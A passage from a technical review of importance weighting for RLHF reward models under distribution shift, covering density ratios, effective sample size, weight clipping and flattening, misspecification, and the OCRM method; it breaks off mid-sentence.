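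The weights in this example depend only on length. Between two language models, drift that doesn't affect the reward, such as a new greeting, makes the full density ratio more variable without improving the correction. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) considers weights computed from a representation that keeps all the information relevant to the label. It proves that these weights can give a lower expected error than weights computed from the full input, even with a misspecified predictor. The result applies to large samples and requires accurate estimates of the density ratios. It also assumes that a suitable representation is available, but for open-ended text nobody knows in advance which features labellers respond to.

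### The cost of drift for a well-specified model

A well-specified model can still make large errors after drift if it has too little data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, measured this cost. They used the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely a typical input and its label determine each parameter. With $n$ labelled examples, the extra loss on the new distribution is, up to a logarithmic factor, at most a constant times

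$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_{\text{new}}\,I_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where $I_{\text{old}}$ and $I_{\text{new}}$ are the information matrices under the two input distributions and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is large when the new inputs depend on parameters that the old inputs determine poorly. Ge and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Shimodaira had compared it only with weighted versions of itself, and only for unlimited data. Their result does not require the density ratio to be bounded.

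We can calculate the trace for the quadratic reward model if we assume that the noise in labellers' scores has constant variance and that the training responses have a mean length of 100 words and a standard deviation of 50. The table shows how many times more labels the model needs to be as accurate on the new responses as it would be without any shift. The figures hold for large samples.

| Mean length of new responses | KL divergence (nats) | Labels needed without weights | Labels needed with weights |
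|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 words | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 200 words | 2 | 7.7 | 420 |
| 300 words | 8 | 60 | 530 million |

At 300 words, the unweighted model needs 60 times as many labels because it has to extrapolate from shorter responses. Weighting multiplies this number by the mean squared weight, which is about 9 million. Poor accuracy on the current policy's responses therefore doesn't prove that a reward model needs weights, and if the model is inaccurate because it has too little data, weights make the problem worse.

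Ge and colleagues proved that weighted maximum likelihood is the best possible method in some cases for misspecified models. This evidence for weighting is weaker than the evidence against it for well-specified models, because the proof covers specially constructed distributions and requires a bounded density ratio.

The rule that well-specified models need no weights also has an exception for flexible kernel methods. When the density ratio is unbounded, fitting them without weights can be less efficient than fitting them with truncated weights, even though the model class contains the true function. Ge and colleagues, who assume a model with a fixed number of parameters, cite earlier work with this result.

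### Flexible models can be misspecified too

Reward models are far more flexible than a straight line. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extended Shimodaira's result to flexible models by studying kernel ridge regression, which predicts an output from an input's similarity to the training inputs and penalizes complicated functions. The measure of similarity, called the kernel, determines which functions the method can represent. Some kernels allow only straight lines, others allow a wide range of smooth functions, and one type approximates very wide neural networks.

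The projection of the true rule is the function with the lowest average squared error among those the method can represent. It depends on the input distribution, because the error is averaged over inputs. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, weighted kernel regression approaches the projection under the distribution its weights imply. This is the training distribution if the weights are equal and the new distribution if they are density ratios. An unweighted predictor therefore has an error that more data cannot remove, equal to the distance between the two projections.

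The distance between the two projections is zero if the method can represent the true rule or can approximate every function as closely as we like, so in either case unweighted training is enough in the long run. Less flexibility than this does not guarantee a distance of zero. For example, no smooth function equals a rule with sudden jumps. Larger models often perform better under covariate shift because adding capacity tends to bring the two projections closer together.

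### One score per response

A reward model can be misspecified however large its network is, because it derives every preference from one score per response and so cannot represent some patterns of preference.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three people who rank three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst. The first person ranks them C, A, B; the second, B, C, A; and the third, A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

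In such cases the best scores depend on the policy that produced the responses. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every response the correct average win rate against the policy's own responses. It need not be correct about any particular pair. We can apply this to the three people:

- If the policy almost always produces A or B, the fit depends mainly on that comparison. A scores 0.69 higher than B, which corresponds to the correct preference of 67%.
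- If the policy almost always produces C, the fit depends on how A and B do against C. A wins a third of its comparisons and scores 0.69 below C. B wins two thirds and scores 0.69 above C. B is now 1.39 ahead of A, so the reward model predicts that people prefer B with a probability of 80%.

The ranking of A and B has reversed although nobody's opinion has changed. A larger network would not help, because it would still produce one score per response. Reweighting helps by making the scores correct on average against the current policy's responses, until the policy changes again.

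Munos and colleagues propose a preference model instead, which takes both responses as input and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, it converges to the true probability for every pair that the training policy can produce, however rarely the pair occurs. That probability does not depend on the policy, so reweighting has nothing to correct. Developers could also keep such a model between rounds of training and add data to it, whereas a reward model needs complete retraining. With limited data, a preference model will still be less accurate on pairs that are rare in its training data. Munos and colleagues expect it to be much less sensitive to the policy in practice, but their summarization experiments do not test this separately.

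### Are reward models misspecified?

Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are misspecified, meaning that the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions the model can represent. In their analysis, overoptimization results from covariate shift under this misspecification. Standard reward modelling therefore targets the wrong parameters from the second policy update onwards, even with unlimited data. Ge and colleagues take the opposite view of modern machine learning in general, arguing that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified.

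Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem uses a tiny network that is certain to be misspecified, so its result may not carry over to a reward model with billions of parameters. The Bradley-Terry form still restricts the larger model, and people with different tastes can produce preferences that don't fit that form, as the three-person example shows. How much this matters depends on how often real preferences form cycles or otherwise depart from Bradley-Terry, which the example doesn't establish.

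The experiments on overoptimization are compatible with both views. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models could have done better because they were less misspecified, and their larger datasets could have helped by reducing the error from extrapolation. Razin and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy when they were trained on other text, which shows that the training distribution matters for datasets of that size, but not that the gap would remain with more data.

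A more decisive experiment would be to train the same reward model on increasingly large sets of pairs from the initial policy and measure its loss on the current policy's pairs. If the loss levelled off above that of a reward model trained on the current policy's pairs, the difference would be due to misspecification, and weights could in principle remove it. If the gap kept shrinking, collecting more data would be better than reweighting.

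### Why weights fade in large networks

A misspecified model has to make errors somewhere, and weights influence where. A network that can fit every training label doesn't have to trade errors on some training examples for errors on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still affect such networks.

In their main experiment, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early on, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but the effect faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% for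 networks with the same class weights but different random starting points. The comparison somewhat favours the differently weighted networks, because their predictions were majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation.

The result also held for text. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to tell whether two sentences have the same meaning, and the versions trained with different weights again became similar. Discarding part of one class, however, had a lasting effect. It shifted the network's predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss did not shift them back.

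These experiments weighted examples by class, while correcting for covariate shift requires weights that depend on the input. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the study on a small scale and added a covariate shift test. Weighting made little difference to accuracy in that test, but the paper suggests its data may not have been suitable for testing this.

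### The theory for separable data

The logistic loss explains much of the fading. Let $z$ be the amount by which a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. For large $z$ the loss on the pair is close to $e^{-z}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log w)}$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from the score difference. For a weight of 20, this is a shift of 3 points, which matters a great deal if typical differences are around 2. But once a network ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, and a shift of 3 points hardly matters when the differences reach 100.

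If a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for why weights cannot change this outcome. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the same point three times, and copying a point does not move the maximum-margin boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for general weights and extended it to non-linear networks under further assumptions about separability.

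Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, found the same behaviour with squared error, for a different reason. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of the inputs fits all the labels. Gradient descent reaches this combination with any positive weights, though faster with some than with others. Zhai and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide neural networks behave almost the same way, and that the result still holds if the weights change during training, as long as they converge to positive values.

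The final network may still be inaccurate on the new distribution, because a network can fit every training label and be wrong elsewhere. In a simplified problem with unequal classes, Wang and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one in eight on balanced test data, whatever the weights.

### Ways to preserve the effect of weights

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, since weights do influence the start of training. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops as well as on the density ratios. Byrd and Lipton found no principled way to choose the stopping time.

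L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the effect in their experiments. It keeps the scores from growing without limit, so the shift of $\log w$ continues to matter. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, does not limit the scores and had no such benefit. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect for reasons that remain unclear. With L2 regularization, the size of the correction again depends on an unrelated setting, the strength of the penalty. Zhai and colleagues add that unless the penalty clearly worsens the fit to the training data, the final network will still be close to the unweighted one.

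Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, such as $1/z$. Multiplying this by a weight gives

$$\frac{w}{z} = \frac{1}{z/w}$$

so a weight of 20 is equivalent to dividing the score difference by 20. The effect is proportional to the difference and doesn't disappear as scores grow. On image datasets with unequal classes or groups, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted logistic loss.

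It would be less convenient for reward models, because score differences would no longer be the log odds of a preference, as they are in the Bradley-Terry model. In Wang and colleagues' theory for unequal classes, the best results also come from cubing the usual weights. A density ratio of 20 would become 8,000, and few preference datasets could support weights that extreme.

### Reward models after one epoch

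Reward models usually receive far less training than the networks in these experiments. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch, because further passes quickly overfitted the training data. In a single epoch, each gradient comes from pairs the network has not seen before, and weighting those pairs makes it an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the current policy's distribution. The theory describes networks that train on the same pairs repeatedly until they fit all of them, which cannot happen in one epoch.

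Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment, the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights would probably still have a considerable effect after one epoch. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the theory of Xu and colleagues also implies that when training is limited in length, weights still affect accuracy by balancing the two distributions.

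Noisy labels keep scores moderate only if the network learns the probabilities rather than the individual labels. If all pairs were equally difficult, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that each chose the more popular response 84% of the time. The best score difference would then be about 1.65, small enough for a shift of 3 points to matter a great deal. But when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in the photograph experiment, the effect of the weights still faded, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. A reward model with billions of parameters could presumably do the same with tens of thousands of comparisons if it saw them often enough. The short training therefore does more than the noise to preserve the effect of the weights.

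This protection can wear off if a developer keeps training the same reward model on the same pairs after every change in the policy. Each round adds more passes over the data, and later weights may have less effect than earlier ones. Starting each time from the original language model avoids this.

Weighting can also change a reward model without improving it. After one epoch, even a well-specified network has not finished learning, and weights direct more of its training towards responses that resemble the current policy's. This could make its scores for those responses more accurate even without misspecification, or less accurate if a few heavily weighted pairs dominate. Ackermann and colleagues obtained better policies by retraining reward models with weights, but we cannot tell from the improvement alone whether the weights corrected for misspecification or redirected limited training.

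Developers can at least test whether the weights have any effect. They can train one reward model with weights and several without, using a different random seed for each, and compare their scores on the current policy's responses. If the weighted model differs from the unweighted ones no more than they differ from one another, the weights had no detectable effect.

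## Weighting preference pairs by policy probabilities

A developer with access to both policies can calculate the exact weight for each labelled pair from the policies' token probabilities. But these weights vary so much that a few nats of drift reduce the effective sample size to a tiny fraction of the data. Practical methods therefore reduce this variation, but as a result they correct for only part of the shift.

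### The weight for a pair

Suppose the initial policy generates two responses to a prompt independently and a labeller picks the winner $y_w$ over the loser $y_l$. The probability of this record is the product of four terms: the prompt's probability, each response's probability, and the probability of the label. Ackermann and colleagues divide the product under the current policy by the product under the initial one:

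$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

The prompt terms in a pair's weight cancel if both policies receive the same prompts, and the label terms cancel if labellers judge both policies' responses by the same rule. The weight is then the product of the two responses' density ratios, so it doesn't depend on which response won.

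In the earlier two-reply example, the policy moves from 20% detailed replies to 80%. Its pairs have these weights:

| Pair | Probability under the initial policy | Probability under the current policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brief replies | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Two detailed replies | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |

The average squared weight for pairs is 10.6, the square of the 3.25 for single replies. A hundred pairs therefore have an effective sample size of about 9.5, compared with 31 for a hundred single replies. The effective sample size is even smaller when the pairs come from a ranking. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one large density ratio inflates eight weights at once.

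Weighted Preference Optimization, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, weights each pair by the numerators alone, $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects the shift only if the initial policy gave every response the same probability. In the example, it would weight two detailed replies 16 times as heavily as two brief ones, when the correct factor is 256.

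### Computing the weight from token probabilities

The logarithm of the weight is a sum over the tokens of both responses:

$$\log w = \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} \ \sum_j \big[\log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log \pi_0(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\big]$$

The earlier response with log probabilities of −37 and −40 contributes 3. If the other response in the pair has −52 and −51, it contributes −1. The log weight is the sum, 2, so the weight is e², or about 7.4. Long responses have probabilities too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the subtraction should come before the exponential. In *VESPO*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also keep their calculation in logarithms until the last step. Ackermann and colleagues took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors to calculate the weights for 278,496 pairs with a billion-parameter policy.

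The probabilities must describe the systems that generate the responses. A common source of error is the sampling temperature, which divides the network's output scores to make sampling more or less random. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* that a ratio does not reflect a change of temperature if the software records log probabilities before applying the temperature. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their labelled pairs at a temperature of 1 and the policy's training responses at 0.7, so an exact weight needs the current policy's probabilities at 0.7.

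Small numerical errors also add up. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) compared a low-precision copy of a language model with the version being trained. The two differed by about 0.02 nats per token, but by 8.9 nats over long responses. An error of 8.9 nats in a log weight changes the weight by a factor of 7,300.

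### An error bound and the largest weight

Ackermann and colleagues bound the error of a reward model that minimizes the weighted loss on $N$ pairs. Let $\tilde\theta$ be its parameters and $\theta^*$ the best possible parameters for the current policy's pairs. If the loss on a pair is at most $C$ and no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

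where $L_\pi$ is the expected loss under the current policy. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this kind of reward model can fit random labels on $N$ pairs. It falls towards zero as $N$ grows if the parameters have a limited size. The factor $W$ appears because a weight can make the loss up to $W$ times as large and up to $W$ times as sensitive to the scores.

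With 278,496 pairs and $\delta$ at 5%, the last term is $0.0051\,WC$. Once $W$ exceeds 194, this term alone is larger than $C$, the highest possible loss, so the bound gives no information. This happens if the current policy makes both responses in even one pair 14 times as likely as the policy that sampled them did.

Drift alone pushes $W$ above this level. If the current policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is $K$ for a single response, it is $2K$ for a pair, so the average weight under the current policy is at least $e^{2K}$. The largest weight is at least the average, so $W$ exceeds 194 before $K$ reaches 2.7 nats.

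Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much worse the unweighted reward model can be. They show that this bound need not vanish with unlimited data, although the actual disadvantage can, as it does when the reward model is well specified. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting preference data closer to the current policy, which would also lower $W$, but they do not work out how many labels to collect.

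### Positive probability without practical overlap

The softmax in a language model's output layer exponentiates each token's score, so every possible response has a nonzero probability. This meets the formal overlap condition but does not guarantee that a finite dataset contains the responses the new policy tends to produce.

Suppose half of the current policy's output consists of responses that it is at least $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely to produce as the initial policy was. The initial policy's total probability for these responses is then at most one in 970 million. The 278,496 pairs contain 556,992 responses, so the expected number from this group is below 0.0006, and the labelled data almost certainly contain none. Log ratios of this size are realistic, because Ackermann and colleagues' policies drifted by tens of nats.

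The formal condition can also fail in systems that use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens and gives all others a probability of zero. Reweighting the preference pairs cannot account for responses that the initial policy could never have produced.

A measured effective sample size doesn't reliably reveal missing responses. In the earlier case where the initial policy gives detailed replies only 1% of the time, many samples of 100 replies contain only brief ones. The current policy gives brief replies 20% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.2/0.99, or about 0.20. Because the weights are equal, the measured effective sample size is 100, the maximum. The average weight is only 0.20 when it should be close to one, which indicates a problem, so developers should check both figures.

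### How quickly the effective data disappear

If log density ratios are normally distributed, the mean squared weight for a single response is $e^{2K}$, as derived earlier. The effective share of the data is one over this number. For a pair, the two ratios multiply and so do their mean squares:

$$\text{share of single responses} = e^{-2K}, \qquad \text{share of pairs} = e^{-4K}$$

Without the normal assumption, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still derives an effective share of at most $e^{-K}$, which becomes $e^{-2K}$ for pairs. The table shows both results for Ackermann and colleagues' dataset.

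| KL divergence per response (nats) | Share of single responses | Share of pairs | Effective pairs out of 278,496 | Most that any distribution allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 67% | 187,000 | 228,000 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 14% | 38,000 | 102,000 |
| 1 | 14% | 1.8% | 5,100 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.034% | 93 | 5,100 |
| 3.1 | 0.20% | 0.0004% | 1.1 | 565 |

At 3.1 nats of drift, the whole dataset has an effective sample size of about one pair. For the 106-token responses in one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, that drift is only 0.03 nats per token. If drift per token is fixed, the effective share falls exponentially as responses get longer. It also falls when drift is uneven across prompts, because the prompts with the most drift dominate the average squared weight.

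In the earlier response-length example, where the standard deviation is 50 words, moving the mean from 100 words to 300 produces 8 nats of drift. The log ratio is exactly normal here, so the effective share of single responses is $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. About 18 of 556,992 old responses would be longer than 300 words. Weighting can make those 18 dominate the fit, but it can't provide more responses that long.

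### Taming the weights

This example compares the remedies on five pairs with log weights of −5, −3, −2, −1 and 1.5 and reward model losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, respectively. The weights average 1.01, close to the expected value of one.

| Method | Weights | Effective pairs | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Density ratios | 0.007, 0.05, 0.14, 0.37, 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
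| Self-normalized ratios | 0.007, 0.05, 0.13, 0.36, 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.007, 0.05, 0.14, 0.37, 1 | 2.1 | 0.83 |
| Flattened with exponent 0.5 | 0.08, 0.22, 0.37, 0.61, 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| Relative to an equal mixture | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.54, 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean over 200 tokens | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

The last four methods compute the average loss by dividing the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights. The raw ratios give an unbiased estimate of 0.95, but it depends almost entirely on one pair. The other methods spread the weight more evenly and move the average back towards the unweighted 0.50.

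Shen and colleagues give a general description of this bias. If $g(w)$ is any reshaped weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g(w)\,f] = c\;\mathbb{E}_Q[f], \qquad Q \propto \pi_0\,g(w)$$

where $c$ is a constant. A reshaped weight therefore trains the reward model for the distribution $Q$ instead of the current policy's. They derived this for policy training, but the identity holds for any loss. For preference pairs, $\pi_0$ here stands for the distribution of pairs.

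**Self-normalizing** divides each weight by the average of all of them:

$$\bar w_i = \frac{w_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j}$$

The estimate is slightly biased because the denominator is random, but the bias disappears as the data grow. Normalizing the weights over the whole dataset only rescales the loss, so the reward model that minimizes it stays the same. Normalizing within each small training batch has a larger effect because it gives every batch the same total weight, which increases the influence of pairs in batches without a heavily weighted pair. Neither method improves the effective sample size of the batch or dataset.

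**Clipping** replaces every weight above a limit $c$ with the limit:

$$g(w) = \min(w, c)$$

Clipping the weights caps $W$ in the error bound, but the bound then applies to $Q$. Clipping introduces bias by underweighting the pairs most typical of the current policy, which have the largest weights. With normal log ratios, clipping at 1 removes 68% of the total weight when drift is 1 nat per response, and 92% when it is 3 nats.

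**Flattening** raises the weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, a method that goes back to Shimodaira:

$$g(w) = w^\eta, \qquad Q \propto \pi_0^{\,1-\eta}\,\pi^{\,\eta}$$

An exponent $\eta$ of 0 ignores the shift, and an exponent of 1 corrects it fully. With normal log ratios, the effective share of pairs becomes $e^{-4\eta^2 K}$. At 3.1 nats, lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.5 raises the effective dataset from one pair to about 12,500. The length example shows the drawback. There, $Q$ has a mean length of $1 + 2\eta$, so with $\eta = 0.5$ the reward model is fitted for responses of 200 words when the policy writes 300. The fitted line has a slope of 0 instead of −2, so it no longer rewards extra length but doesn't discourage it either.

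**Relative weights** compare the current policy with a mixture of both policies, of which a share $\alpha$ is the old distribution:

$$g(w) = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}$$

No weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 for an equal mixture and 10 for $\alpha = 0.9$. On old data alone, the weighting acts as a smooth form of clipping and has a similar bias. It is exact if the labelled pairs come from the mixture. A developer who replaces a tenth of the pairs with newly labelled ones from the current policy can therefore use $\alpha = 0.9$ without bias. The effective share is then at least 10%, because the new pairs already make up a tenth of the data.

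**The geometric mean over tokens** uses an exponent of $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

$$g(w) = w^{1/T}$$

The distribution $Q$ then differs for each length. If every token has a log ratio of 0.03, a 50-token response has a density ratio of 4.5 and a 200-token response has one of 403, but with length normalization both receive a weight of 1.03. When Shen and colleagues divided the log ratio by the length while training a policy, training collapsed around step 350. It remained stable when they didn't. They attribute the collapse to long responses dominating the updates, which encouraged even longer ones. A reward model trained on fixed pairs has no such immediate feedback, but its weights would still understate the drift of long responses.

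Ackermann and colleagues combined flattening and relative weights in their language-model experiments, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. They describe the exponent $\eta$ as roughly a geometric mean for 106-token responses, but the geometric mean over a pair of these would use 1/212, or 0.0047. With their settings, the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and even a pair with a log ratio of −40 has a weight of 0.96. The weights therefore stay very close to one, which matters for interpreting the improvements they found after retraining.

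### Measurements from policy training

In 2026, researchers measured effective sample sizes for density ratios used to correct the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. To save time, many systems generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy while the current version is in training. They then multiply each term of the gradient by a density ratio. Because these weights correct policy gradients rather than reward models, the measurements show how the ratios behave but not whether weighting makes a reward model more accurate.

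In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using responses from a copy ten updates old. They clipped whole-response ratios at 8, which had delayed collapse longest in their comparison of clipping and masking methods. The effective sample size still declined and then collapsed, after which KL divergence spiked and accuracy dropped sharply. To address this, they scale down the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective share.

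Li and colleagues kept the generating copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy fixed while the policy trained, and measured the ratios of individual tokens. The effective share fell below one half at step 11, when the average log ratio was −0.15 nats per token. The formula for normal log ratios predicts a share that low only at −0.35. The share fell sooner because a few tokens had very large ratios. The sum of log ratios over a long response is probably closer to normal, but the mean squared weight depends on the upper tail, where the normal approximation is least reliable. The shares in the earlier table may therefore be too high.

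Li and colleagues update the generating copy whenever the effective share falls below one half. For a reward model, the equivalent is collecting new labels, which is far more expensive. If the log ratios are normally distributed, the effective share of preference pairs falls to one half at only 0.17 nats. Preference data also have to remain usable for much longer, because they are usually collected before reinforcement learning begins.

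The effective share can be high for token ratios even when whole-response weights are useless. Fakoor and colleagues use the token-level share to limit each update, and they note that response length alone does not lower it. But a preference label applies to whole responses. If the share is 90% per token and the token ratios are independent, the share for a pair of 100-token responses is $0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a billion.

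Some remedies used for policy gradients would harm reward-model training. Shen and colleagues multiply a power of the weight by an exponential that suppresses very large values. With their settings for responses that score above average, the largest weight among the five pairs would be reduced to 0.0006. This keeps policy training stable, but a reward model would lose the pair that best represents the current policy. The closest use to reward modelling is in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies whole-response ratios to a supervised fine-tuning loss and reports strong results, although that loss still trains a policy.

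### The reward model sets its own weights

The best policy for the KL-penalized objective has a density ratio proportional to $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$. For a pair, this gives

$$w^*(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\exp\big((r_\theta(x,y_w) + r_\theta(x,y_l))/\beta\big)}{Z(x)^2}$$

The weight depends on the sum of the two scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss depends on their difference. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that preferences leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. That constant doubles when two scores are added. A developer who left out $Z(x)$ and calculated weights from the scores alone would therefore give too much weight to prompts whose responses all happen to score high.

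The formula also relates the loss of data to the penalty. If scores for the initial policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the best policy has a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. With a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.5 nats for $\beta = 1$, 2 nats for $\beta = 0.5$ and 8 nats for $\beta = 0.25$. At the same standard deviation, the 278,496 pairs shrink to about one effective pair when $\beta$ is 0.4.

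The proxy reward, the learned score that stands in for true quality, thus determines how much each pair counts when developers retrain it. If it overrates a response by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the response's density ratio rises by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, before normalization. A pair containing that response gains influence, and its label can correct the mistake, but only if the dataset contains such a pair. The correction also changes the best policy, so the weights are out of date as soon as the policy adapts to the new scores.

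### How an imperfect proxy amplifies error

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses these self-determined weights in a simplified setting. Inputs are vectors of independent normal variables, and the true reward is a polynomial function of the input's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first learns the direction and then fits the curve by weighted regression. The paper measures quality by comparing the true reward of the resulting policy with that of a target policy.

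They compare two kinds of weight for the regression. The idealized version uses $\exp(y/\beta)$, where $y$ is the observed reward of an example. The practical version uses $\exp(\hat r(x)/\beta)$, where $\hat r$ is a frozen proxy. With proxy weights, the part of the policy's shortfall that comes from learning is at most proportional to

$$\frac{D}{\beta}\left[A^{1/2}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \varepsilon\right) + A^{1/4}\,(T\delta)^{-1/4}\right]$$

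Here $m$ is the number of neurons, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the learned direction, and $T$ is the number of labelled examples. The parameter $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails. The factor $D$ measures how well the weighted data cover the policies between the target and the learned one. The factor $A$ is an upper limit on the density ratio of the policy that the proxy would produce, so it plays the same role as $W$.

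The factor $A$ increases the errors from both the network's limited accuracy and limited data. When $A$ is large, the proxy may concentrate the weight on a narrow region of high scores, so the regression depends on few examples. Higuchi and colleagues show that $A$ can grow as fast as $\beta^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of independent directions in the network's features.

Suppose the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, $d$ is 10 and the coverage factor stays the same. Halving $\beta$ then multiplies the first error term by up to 64 with proxy weights and up to 3.4 with idealized weights. It multiplies the second by up to 11 and 2.6, respectively. Offsetting the rise in the second term would take up to about 16,000 times as many examples with proxy weights and 45 times as many with idealized weights. The error terms would grow less with a proxy that has a better-behaved peak.

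Exponential weights can be harmful in this analysis, but they can also make the relevant signal easier to find while the network is still learning the hidden direction. This requires $\beta$ to stay above a fixed threshold, because below it a few misleading examples with high rewards could dominate. Higuchi and colleagues therefore favour a large $\beta$ at first and a smaller one once the network has learned the direction.

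The idealized weights cannot be computed directly from preference data, because they require a numerical reward for each example and a comparison records only which response won. Any score in the exponent must therefore come from a reward model, whose errors carry over into the weights.

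## Experiments with importance-weighted reward models

Ackermann and colleagues ran the main test of importance weighting for reward models on text, applying Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) to summarization and chat. OCRM produced better policies than standard reinforcement learning. But its weights were so close to one that they could have changed the reward model only slightly, and much of the improvement probably came from the method's change to the KL penalty.

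### How the method works

Retraining the reward model after every policy update, as the theory requires, would take far too long, so OCRM works in rounds. The preference pairs and their labels stay the same throughout. If $\pi_{i-1}$ is the policy at the start of round $i$, the round has four steps:

1. Calculate the weight of each labelled pair from the probabilities that $\pi_{i-1}$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$ give its two responses.
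2. Train a reward model $r_i$ on all the pairs, multiplying each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by its weight.
3. Reset the parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm that depend on the old reward model.
4. Train the policy against $r_i$ until it has generated another 100,000 responses.

The first round is ordinary RLHF because the policy has not changed yet, so every weight is one. A three-round run therefore uses one unweighted reward model and two weighted ones.

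The reinforcement learning algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a value network to predict the score a response will get, and reinforces responses that score higher than predicted. These predictions are wrong once the reward model changes, so step 3 resets the value network and the optimizer.

OCRM also changes the KL penalty. In round $i$, the policy maximizes

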